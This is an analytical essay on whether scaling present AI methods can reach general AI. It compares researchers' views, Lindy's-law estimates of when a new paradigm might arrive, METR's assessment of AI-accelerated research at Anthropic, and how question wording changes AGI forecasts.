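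Marcus may be asking for a small change or a large one, depending on where the symbols have to be. His comments on recent coding systems suggest that it is enough for a model to call a code interpreter. If so, much of what he is asking for already exists, and people who hold the broad reading can accept it. If the symbols have to be inside the model, developers need a new architecture, and deep learning would be only part of it. Even that architecture would not clearly fall outside the widest reading.

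In March 2026, Marcus argued in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that company leaders were coming to agree with him. He quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was betting on a new architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. In that remark, Altman said that a better architecture could be found, but not that AGI was impossible without it. Marcus also wrote that, as he predicted, scaling has not led to AGI. This is true but weak evidence for his view, because most people who believe in scaling did not expect AGI by March 2026 either.

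### Sutskever on how people learn

Sutskever thinks the deepest problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he gave Patel the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

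Part of his complaint is about sample efficiency, or how much data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. Sutskever said a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. A writer who surveyed the alternatives for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had over 100,000 times as much practice on the road.

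Sutskever recognises that this comparison is unfair to the machine. Evolution may have given people most of what they need for seeing and moving, and he thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. This is close to Amodei's reply that pretraining does for models some of what evolution did for people. But Sutskever points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, though our ancestors did neither. He infers that evolution must have supplied a good general way of learning, and he takes its existence in people as proof that machines could have it too. He allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would be another obstacle.

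Sutskever says that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, yet understands what they know more deeply, but LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has already seen as much data as the largest models. If LeCun's way of counting is right, children may be less efficient learners than Sutskever suggests, and training on more video might close much of the gap without a new principle.

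Defenders of scaling can also reply that inefficiency doesn't matter much, because a company has to teach a model a skill only once before millions of copies can use it. Such training works well where examples are plentiful or a program can check the answers, but less well in jobs where every case is different. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues for an extreme version of the opposing view. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. Much of that confidence comes from the definition. If general AI only has to match people's performance, it doesn't matter how slowly it learned, except on tasks that are new to it.

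Sutskever says commercial circumstances prevent him from discussing the idea he thinks is missing, so it is hard to judge how large it is. He does discuss value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas reasoning models are usually trained with feedback only on the final result. But he expects a value function only to save compute, because anything done with one can also be done without it, more slowly. The principle he thinks is missing is more basic. He seems to expect it to be a form of deep learning, which would be consistent with the widest reading of the scaling hypothesis.

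He divides the field's recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, which lasted until about 2025. He says companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, and that it left the industry with more companies than ideas. He expects research to matter more again, now with big computers. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, after the interview, but OpenAI partly credits research for that, so the fall doesn't settle whether he was right.

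### Sutton and learning after release

Today's models lack continual learning because developers freeze their parameters after training. A model can still learn from text in its context, but it loses what it learned once that text is gone. Patel guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company makes a net contribution within six months, and six months of experience is far more than a million tokens of context can hold. Defenders of scaling reply that models can keep notes and that contexts can grow.

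Sutskever thinks continual learning changes what developers should aim for. He says a human being is not an AGI by the usual definition, because a person starts a job with a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old that could learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a system that already knows how to do every job.

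Sutton goes further and rejects the idea of a separate training stage. He argued in his 2025 interview that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. Since they have no goal in the world, they cannot learn from what happens whether they acted well or badly. A system that learns by acting can learn this from the results. With temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, it can start learning before the final outcome. At every step, the system estimates how much reward lies ahead. If the next step makes the prospects look better or worse than expected, it corrects the earlier estimate immediately.

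Reinforcement learning already gives language models goals and rewards, as a defender of the broad reading could point out, but engineers choose the tasks and the learning normally stops before release. Sutton wants AI systems to learn continually from ordinary experience. This approach would replace pretraining, though the system could still be a deep network, as the game-playing agents of 2017 were.

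LeCun and Sutton both want machines to learn from the world, but they favour different methods. A JEPA can learn a great deal by watching video, without any reward, while Sutton's learner depends on acting and observing the results. The two methods could be combined, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions needs less trial and error. Transformer notes that for now this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

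### Hassabis's even odds

In an often-quoted estimate from July 2025, Demis Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "kind of 50/50 whether new things are needed" or whether scaling existing methods would be enough (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He had just described scaling as happening in pretraining, in later training and while a model answers, so his estimate covers all three. He then said that about half of DeepMind's resources went to new ideas, but that figure describes how DeepMind divides its resources and is separate from his estimate of the odds.

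By January 2026, Demis Hassabis was leaning towards the view that one or two more big innovations will be necessary, as he told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. But he rejected LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end. He is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of general AI, and doubts only whether they will be the sole component.

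Hassabis also proposed a test of originality in 2025, asking whether an AI could have invented the transformer or a game as good as Go. He thought the systems of the time could make only incremental improvements. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond that, but it doesn't quite meet his test, because he considers coming up with the right question much harder than solving a conjecture, and Bernhard Riemann posed this one in 1859.

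In April 2026, Hassabis said that scaling still brought gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start, and that several major advances were still needed. He nevertheless saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

### Money for the alternatives

LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors included Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (Financial Express) reports that the company is starting with fundamental research and has an early partnership in healthcare. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds. World Labs,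 founded by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, also raised $1 billion. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion by November 2025 without a product.

These sums are small compared with the investment in scaling. Writing in Fortune (2025), Marcus put investment in the scaling hypothesis at around half a trillion dollars, about a hundred times what the three companies have raised together. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever replied that the largest companies split their research among many projects, and that a new idea doesn't require the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

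If he is right, a good alternative should produce clear results on a modest budget, and each further year without a breakthrough will count more heavily against these companies. The lack of one means little so far because AMI Labs is less than a year old. Its founders also have as much to gain from doubts about scaling as Amodei has from confidence in it. The large companies are pursuing alternatives too. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large generative models that simulate the world. If world models turn out to be the missing idea, a company that also scales language models may be the one that makes them work.

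## The view that a missing idea would cost little time

Even if LeCun or Sutskever is right that general AI needs a new idea, that idea might arrive soon. If it does, the dispute over scaling matters less to forecasts of when general AI will arrive than it seems to. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues for this by estimating how often ideas that big come along. Others expect AI systems to do the research that finds the missing idea, which could shorten the wait further.

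Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was answering people who say that language models can never become general AI and conclude that general AI is too distant to worry about. He accepts their premise for the sake of argument but disputes their conclusion.

### How long until the next big idea?

Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length (2024). He treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor general AI would share with today's models. He thinks general AI will very likely be a neural network, because the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun would keep deep learning but not language models, while Marcus would combine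 deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore considers a missing idea as important as the transformer and one as important as deep learning.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose an era lasts T years in total, and people ask about it at a random moment, when it is a years old. The fraction of the era that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. More than t years remain if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is less than a/(a + t). A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of a/(a + t) of being below a/(a + t), so:

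P(more than t further years) = a/(a + t)

This probability is one half when t = a, so the median wait equals the era's present age. It is three quarters when t = a/3, so the wait has a 25% chance of being shorter than a third of that age. The table applies the formula to four of Alexander's landmarks. He gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning.

| A new idea as important as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within five years |
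|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 8% |

Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as believers in language models expect general AI to take. Someone sure a new idea is needed should still take seriously the possibility that it arrives by about 2030. This is a good answer to people who treat the need for a new idea as a reason to stop worrying.

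It doesn't show that the delay would be short, because the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next idea as important as the transformer takes more than 27 years. Amodei gives a 90% chance of his "country of geniuses" within ten years. Someone who trusts the formula and thinks general AI needs another idea as important as the transformer can give general AI at most a 53% chance of arriving in that time, or 38% if the idea has to be as important as deep learning. A ten-year forecast therefore still depends heavily on whether scaling is enough.

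### Problems with the rule

The starting date matters little. Dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 instead of from 2010 lowers the median wait from 16 years to 14. The choice of which ideas count as comparable matters much more, as the table shows, and it depends on judgement. Alexander's list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so it leaves out the LSTM, the older network that Altman compared the transformer with. A list that includes lesser ideas from recent years but not from earlier decades makes progress seem to have sped up.

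It is also doubtful that people are asking at a random moment in the era, as the formula assumes. They are asking about the next paradigm now because language models have become good enough to make general AI seem close. The formula gives waits that are too short if such interest usually comes early in an era, and too long if people mostly ask once an approach is running into trouble.

Another way to estimate the wait is to count how often such ideas have arrived. Alexander lists two ideas at least as important as deep learning, including deep learning itself, in the roughly 70 years since the first neural networks. If such ideas arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of another within five years is about 13%, compared with 24% from Lindy's law. Counting the transformer as a third idea raises these figures to about 19% and 36%. Two or three events are very little evidence, but this method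 is also reasonable, and it roughly halves Alexander's probabilities.

Alexander would call a steady rate too pessimistic. He accepts that ideas may get harder to find, but says that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances about constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. The growth in researchers is good reason to expect shorter gaps than in the 1970s. But he also argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, many of the new researchers aren't looking for one. Hassabis's remark that about half of DeepMind's resources go to new ideas suggests that some of them are, but not all.

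A bigger problem is that the next major idea may not be the missing one. It might make models much cheaper to run, for example, without helping them learn on the job. If only half the ideas as important as the transformer would supply what is missing, the chance of getting the right one within three years falls from 25% to about 13%. General AI might also need two such ideas, as Hassabis thinks possible. And the formula assumes that every era ends, so it ignores the possibility that nobody ever finds the idea.

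### From invention to use

An invention also takes time to become useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they now have the computers they needed. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a very large model.

This view is plausible for an idea that runs on today's chips and learns from today's data, but some candidates wouldn't do both. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions brain-like chips and analog computing among the changes a paradigm shift might bring, and both would require new hardware. Sutton's learner has to act and wait for results from the outside world, and more computing power doesn't make them arrive faster.

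Some readers of Alexander's essay raised a related objection by the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system trained to imitate people can't become a true continual learner through later training. If Byrnes is right, developers could reuse their computers but perhaps not their models. Other readers replied that companies have had little commercial reason to try to build continual learners. Companies release new models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each release. The lack of continual learning may therefore be partly due to low demand, which would make it weaker evidence of a fundamental obstacle than it appears.

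Researchers may also take years to recognise a good idea. LeCun proposed his design in 2022, and four years later its published successes are still mostly in simple robot tasks. If it turns out to be the missing idea, the delay will have come from making it work rather than from inventing it.

Alexander's last argument is that new paradigms tend to take over when an old one stops turning more computing power into better results. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, and then expects scaling to resume from where it stopped. He concludes that extrapolating from today's models is the best way to forecast progress, even if those models can't reach general AI.

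This only works if one of those proposals is good enough. His own list has a 43-year gap between networks with several layers and modern deep learning, though researchers had plenty of proposals throughout it. A stall could also reduce the money available for the search, because a company facing the bankruptcy risk that Amodei described could not easily pay for a change of direction.

### Could AI systems find the idea themselves?

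An AI system would only have to be good at AI research, not general, to find the missing idea. A model that can't learn an unfamiliar office job might still design a network that can. In that case scaling could lead to general AI indirectly, even if LeCun, Marcus and Sutton are right about the limits of present systems.

Sarma and colleagues describe, without endorsing, the contrary view that present architectures may be unable to invent the ones that would reach general AI. On this view, combining neural networks with symbols, or building good world models, takes creative leaps that current systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make the breakthrough first. Some readers of Alexander's essay similarly distinguished applying a known pattern to new cases from finding a new kind of pattern, and thought language models do the second badly. Another reader pointed out that people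 find this hard too. Most researchers never invent anything like the transformer, so the relevant comparison is with the few who do.

Recent mathematics is evidence against the strongest form of the claim. Genewein and colleagues cite AI work from 2026 on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a certain kind of logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof. This is hard to describe as applying a familiar pattern to a new case.

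But people had already posed the question, and a computer could check the answer. AI research is partly like this, since a developer can train a small version of a new architecture and measure its loss. Sutskever's problem is harder to delegate, because researchers have no agreed test of whether a model generalises as well as a person, and a method that does well at small scale may fail at large scale.

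### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their combined effort equalled about two and a half people working full-time, and that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

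METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

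Two objections would make the increase smaller. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic had started from an unusually low rate and was catching up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Toby Ord also got about 1.4, by arguing that Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier ones, and that such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

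Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to achieve it, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by exactly how much.

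METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2 on METR's scale, AI would account for about 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic withheld most of the reasoning behind it.

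Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
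2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the amount of labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

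Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considers such self-reports hard to interpret. Cotra also started from METR's estimate that progress has doubled, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

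The findings still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold of making two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the July models were already past the company's early warning threshold.

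This evidence more strongly supports the claim that AI can quickly improve the current approach than the claim that it can find a new one. METR measured well-specified tasks and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. One researcher credited promising discoveries to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this account, people supply the ideas and Claude makes them quick to test. That would help a search for a new paradigm if testing is the slow part, but much less if the hard part is thinking of the right idea.

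The division of labour is changing, however. Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, though its view had changed several times as it received more information. If the search for new ideas also ran at twice the old speed, Alexander's median wait for another transformer would fall from nine years to four and a half. Cotra considers that each speed-up might bring the next one sooner, which would shorten the wait much more. But faster research also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so the third step of Cotra's own argument counts against this.

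### Scaling as the cause but not the method

Genewein and colleagues treat scaling and paradigm shifts as separate pathways from general AI to superintelligence, alongside groups of cooperating AI systems and AI that improves itself. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, but the distinctions are also useful for thinking about progress towards general AI. The pathways can run at the same time, and progress on one can help another. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to look harder for a new paradigm if scaling reaches a ceiling, much as Alexander does. Unlike Alexander, they consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict and do not estimate how long one would take.

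They distinguish such shifts from "evolutions" of the present approach, which many researchers are already working on with the largest models. They count continual learning and better memory as evolutions, and they think some evolutions will be necessary for general AI. Completely new architectures or training procedures count as paradigm shifts. One example is a switch to pretraining by reinforcement learning, which is close to what Sutton wants. The boundary isn't always clear, and they discuss world models under both headings.

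A discovery by an AI system should be classified by what was discovered, regardless of who or what discovered it. If a large group of AI agents found a thousand small improvements to the training of transformers, and these led to general AI, that would count as scaling alone on the broad reading but not on the strict one. If the agents instead reached general AI by inventing an architecture as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM, that would be a paradigm shift on both readings, even though scaling had made the discovery possible. It would count as a continuation only on the widest reading, and only if the new architecture was a form of deep learning.

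Such an event wouldn't prove that the new idea was necessary, because larger versions of the old models might have reached the same result later. It would only show which route came first, so forecasters have to specify in advance whether they are predicting which route will come first or whether a new idea is necessary.

Faster AI research can therefore raise the chance of general AI while lowering the chance that scaling alone produces it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that general AI arrives by 2035 through scaling alone and a 20% chance that it arrives by then through a new idea. After reading METR's findings, this person might lower the chance for scaling alone to 25%, because a new idea could now produce general AI first, and raise the chance for a new idea to 35%. The total would rise from 50% to 60%.

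## Wording the question so that it can have a probability

Published estimates of whether present methods will lead to general AI range from "very unlikely" to 95%. Much of that range comes from wording, because the questions differ in how much new invention they allow. One person could give all the published answers without contradiction. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have a different problem, because two people who disagree completely about scaling can give the same date.

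### Three polls with different questions

In November 2020, readers of an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk answered a poll on how general AI would come about. Their combined estimates were 33.5% for deep learning with small variations, 43.1% for one to three more insights on a similar level to deep learning, and 25.4% for more than three. The organisers' example of a small variation was a future GPT model with more scale and reinforcement learning. Between 67 and 77 people answered each question.

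These add up to 102%, although at most one of the three can happen and general AI may never arrive. The organisers had warned people not to exceed 100%, but not everyone answered all three questions. Another set of estimates in the poll is even less consistent. The estimated chance that scaling would stop improving AI before general AI arrived was 42.8%. This could happen because developers couldn't keep scaling (24.5%) or because they kept scaling without further gains (31.6%). These two probabilities should add up to 42.8%, but they add up to 56.1%. People often give a higher total when they consider the causes of an event one at a time.

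Even so, the poll distinguishes whether scaling will keep helping from whether it will be enough. At face value, respondents gave a 57% chance that scaling would keep improving AI for as long as necessary, but only a 33.5% chance that small variations on deep learning would be enough. They therefore gave at least about a 24% chance that scaling would keep helping but not be enough.

The estimates also depend on what counts as an insight on the level of deep learning, and commenters disagreed about that. One commenter's past examples included the formula for a single artificial neuron and Q-learning, an early reinforcement learning method. For this commenter, a future example would be a successor to backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to correct each parameter. The same commenter ranked two other possible advances lower: a cure for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly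 to fool a network) and a way for networks to learn from several senses at once without labels. Another commenter considered deep learning so important that they were surprised how many people expected to need more insights like it, and guessed that those people rated deep learning lower.

Needing three more insights is not very pessimistic when something as small as a formula for one neuron counts as an insight. Three more ideas as important as deep learning would take about a century at the rate Alexander's list implies.

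In *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus a much easier question. In late 2024 the median answer from 267 forecasters was 95%, and the mean was about 85%. The mean was lower because a minority had serious doubts. For instance, if 85% of the forecasters had answered 95%, the rest would have averaged about 28%. The question matches the widest reading of "scaling alone", under which even LeCun's architecture would count as a yes, so the 95% is little evidence for scaling.

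The third poll is the source of the 76% of AI researchers who doubted that scaling would produce general AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran it for a report that a panel of 24 researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The statement concerned "scaling up current AI approaches", which could mean building larger versions of the same models, or could also include reinforcement learning and everything else that researchers were already trying. News reports interpreted the phrase differently. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, while Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models. "Dead end"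 also overstates the result, since large models could be necessary for general AI without being enough.

AAAI (2025) reports that about 67% of its 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and that a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If the share who chose general AI was between those two figures, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Many respondents also had views close to Marcus's, as 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. The survey is therefore good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among academic researchers in early 2025, but weaker evidence about the views of people who train the largest models.

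A share of respondents is also not a probability. Suppose the 24% who weren't doubters all thought general AI through scaling was 70% likely. If the 76% who doubted it all meant a 5% chance, the average would be 21%, and if they all meant 40%, it would be 47%. The forum poll's 33.5% is about halfway between these averages, so the two sets of respondents may not have disagreed.

| Poll | What counted as more of the same | Closest reading | Result |
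|---|---|---|---|
| Forum poll, 2020 | Deep learning without another insight on its level | Between broad and widest | 33.5% |
| Barnett, late 2024 | Anything based on deep learning | Widest | Median 95%, mean 85% |
| AAAI, 2025 | "Current AI approaches", scaled up | Strict or broad, depending on the respondent | 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

Each reading includes everything that the narrower ones allow, so a consistent person's probability cannot fall from the strict reading to the broad one to the widest. Someone who gave 10% for the strict reading, 35% for the broad and 95% for the widest would have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey if they read the question strictly, been close to the average in the forum poll, and matched the median on Metaculus.

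### How definitions change the date

A small wording error can change what a forecast is about. One question in the forum poll was about world economic growth doubling, when the organisers meant the size of the world economy. They added a corrected version after a reader pointed out the mistake. The combined estimates were 47% for the original and 61% for the correction, though the same people did not necessarily answer both.

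Different definitions of general AI have produced a much larger gap between forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Another group was asked about every occupation instead of every task, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

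An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents expected machines to reach the second milestone 69 years after the first. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first might well make full automation seem remote.

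The instructions for both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The later date was therefore not meant to allow time for businesses to adopt the technology, although Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Even with the same definition, the form of the question affects the forecast. Half of the respondents were given fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 or 50, and gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within each. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until each was reached. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away for people who were given years and 17 for people who were given probabilities. A forecaster who answers in both forms can at least check whether their own views are this unstable.

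Better wording won't remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A precise question makes it possible to tell these disagreements from those caused by wording. The survey's two definitions don't mention how developers would build the machines, so neither date shows what researchers thought of scaling.

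### Splitting a forecast into parts

Suppose two people both give a 60% chance of general AI by 2040. One is an optimist about scaling on the broad reading, and the other is a sceptic. Each forecast combines the chance that scaling is enough with the chance of general AI by 2040 in either case:

P(general AI by 2040) = P(scaling is enough) × P(by 2040 if it is) + P(scaling is not enough) × P(by 2040 if it is not)

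For the optimist, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. For the sceptic, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.60. The optimist thinks scaling will probably work, but that general AI would be a long way off if it didn't. The sceptic thinks scaling will probably fail, but expects a new idea fairly soon.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 80% | 20% |
| General AI by 2040 | 60% | 60% |
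| General AI by 2040, after learning that scaling is enough | 70% | 90% |
| General AI by 2040, after learning that scaling is not enough | 20% | 52.5% |
| Scaling is enough, after general AI arrives by 2040 | 93% | 30% |
| Scaling is enough, after 2040 passes without general AI | 60% | 5% |

Firm evidence that scaling is not enough should cut the optimist's forecast by 40 percentage points but the sceptic's by only 7.5. The last two rows come from Bayes' rule. Of the optimist's 60% for general AI by 2040, 56 points come from futures in which scaling is enough, so if general AI arrives by then, the optimist's probability that scaling is enough should be 56/60, or 93%. The optimist and the sceptic would still disagree widely about scaling after general AI arrived, unless they also learned how its developers had built it.

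The parts are also easier to check than the total. For the roughly 14 years until 2040, Alexander's formula gives a 61% chance of another idea as important as the transformer and a 47% chance of one as important as deep learning. The sceptic's 52.5% is between the two, which is somewhat generous, since the next big idea may not be the missing one. The optimist's 20% is low by the same standard, and the optimist should have a reason for expecting new ideas to come more slowly than the formula predicts.

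Some evidence suggests that splitting forecasts helps people find their disagreements. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* describes a discussion in which people published their probabilities for when general AI would arrive, usually with their assumptions. One participant, for example, gave a 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state and so not get general AI before 2100, and readers could dispute that number directly. Two participants said in the comments that they had changed their forecasts, and several others did so elsewhere. That is a small number, and changing a forecast does not always improve it.

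Splitting a forecast can also show that a person's numbers are inconsistent. A participant in the 2020 forum poll would have answered one question with 41%, but three of their other answers implied 47.6%, so they planned to enter that instead. Another reader replied that they should reconsider all four answers, because this question only happened to come last.

### The trouble with long chains

Splitting a forecast into many steps can produce a very low probability. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the steps before it.

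| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
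| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest estimate comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expect at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. Hardware would then still be at least 1,000 times less cost-efficient, so general AI could match the brain's cost only if it needed far less computation than a brain does.

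"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a probability of 0.4% for AI that does nearly all valuable work, including manual work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. The paper explicitly excludes an expensive superhuman AGI. For general AI that only has to exist, the paper's first two estimates give 24%, and adding the five possible causes of delay reduces this to about 9%. Changing the definition therefore raises the forecast more than twentyfold, though this comparison is rough because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

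Their 60% for algorithms is for a step they describe as the discovery of fundamental algorithmic improvements, so even this figure is not an estimate of whether scaling is enough. The description suggests that they expected present methods to fall short.

A common objection is that multiplying enough probabilities together makes almost any forecast look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and discuss two ways such a calculation can go wrong. It can leave out alternative routes, so that a step looks necessary when it isn't, and it can count the same difficulty twice. For example, if AI systems are cheap to run because they need little computation, the world also needs fewer new chips to run them, so building enough chips becomes more likely. Someone who estimates the chip step without assuming that AI is already cheap to run will make it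 too low.

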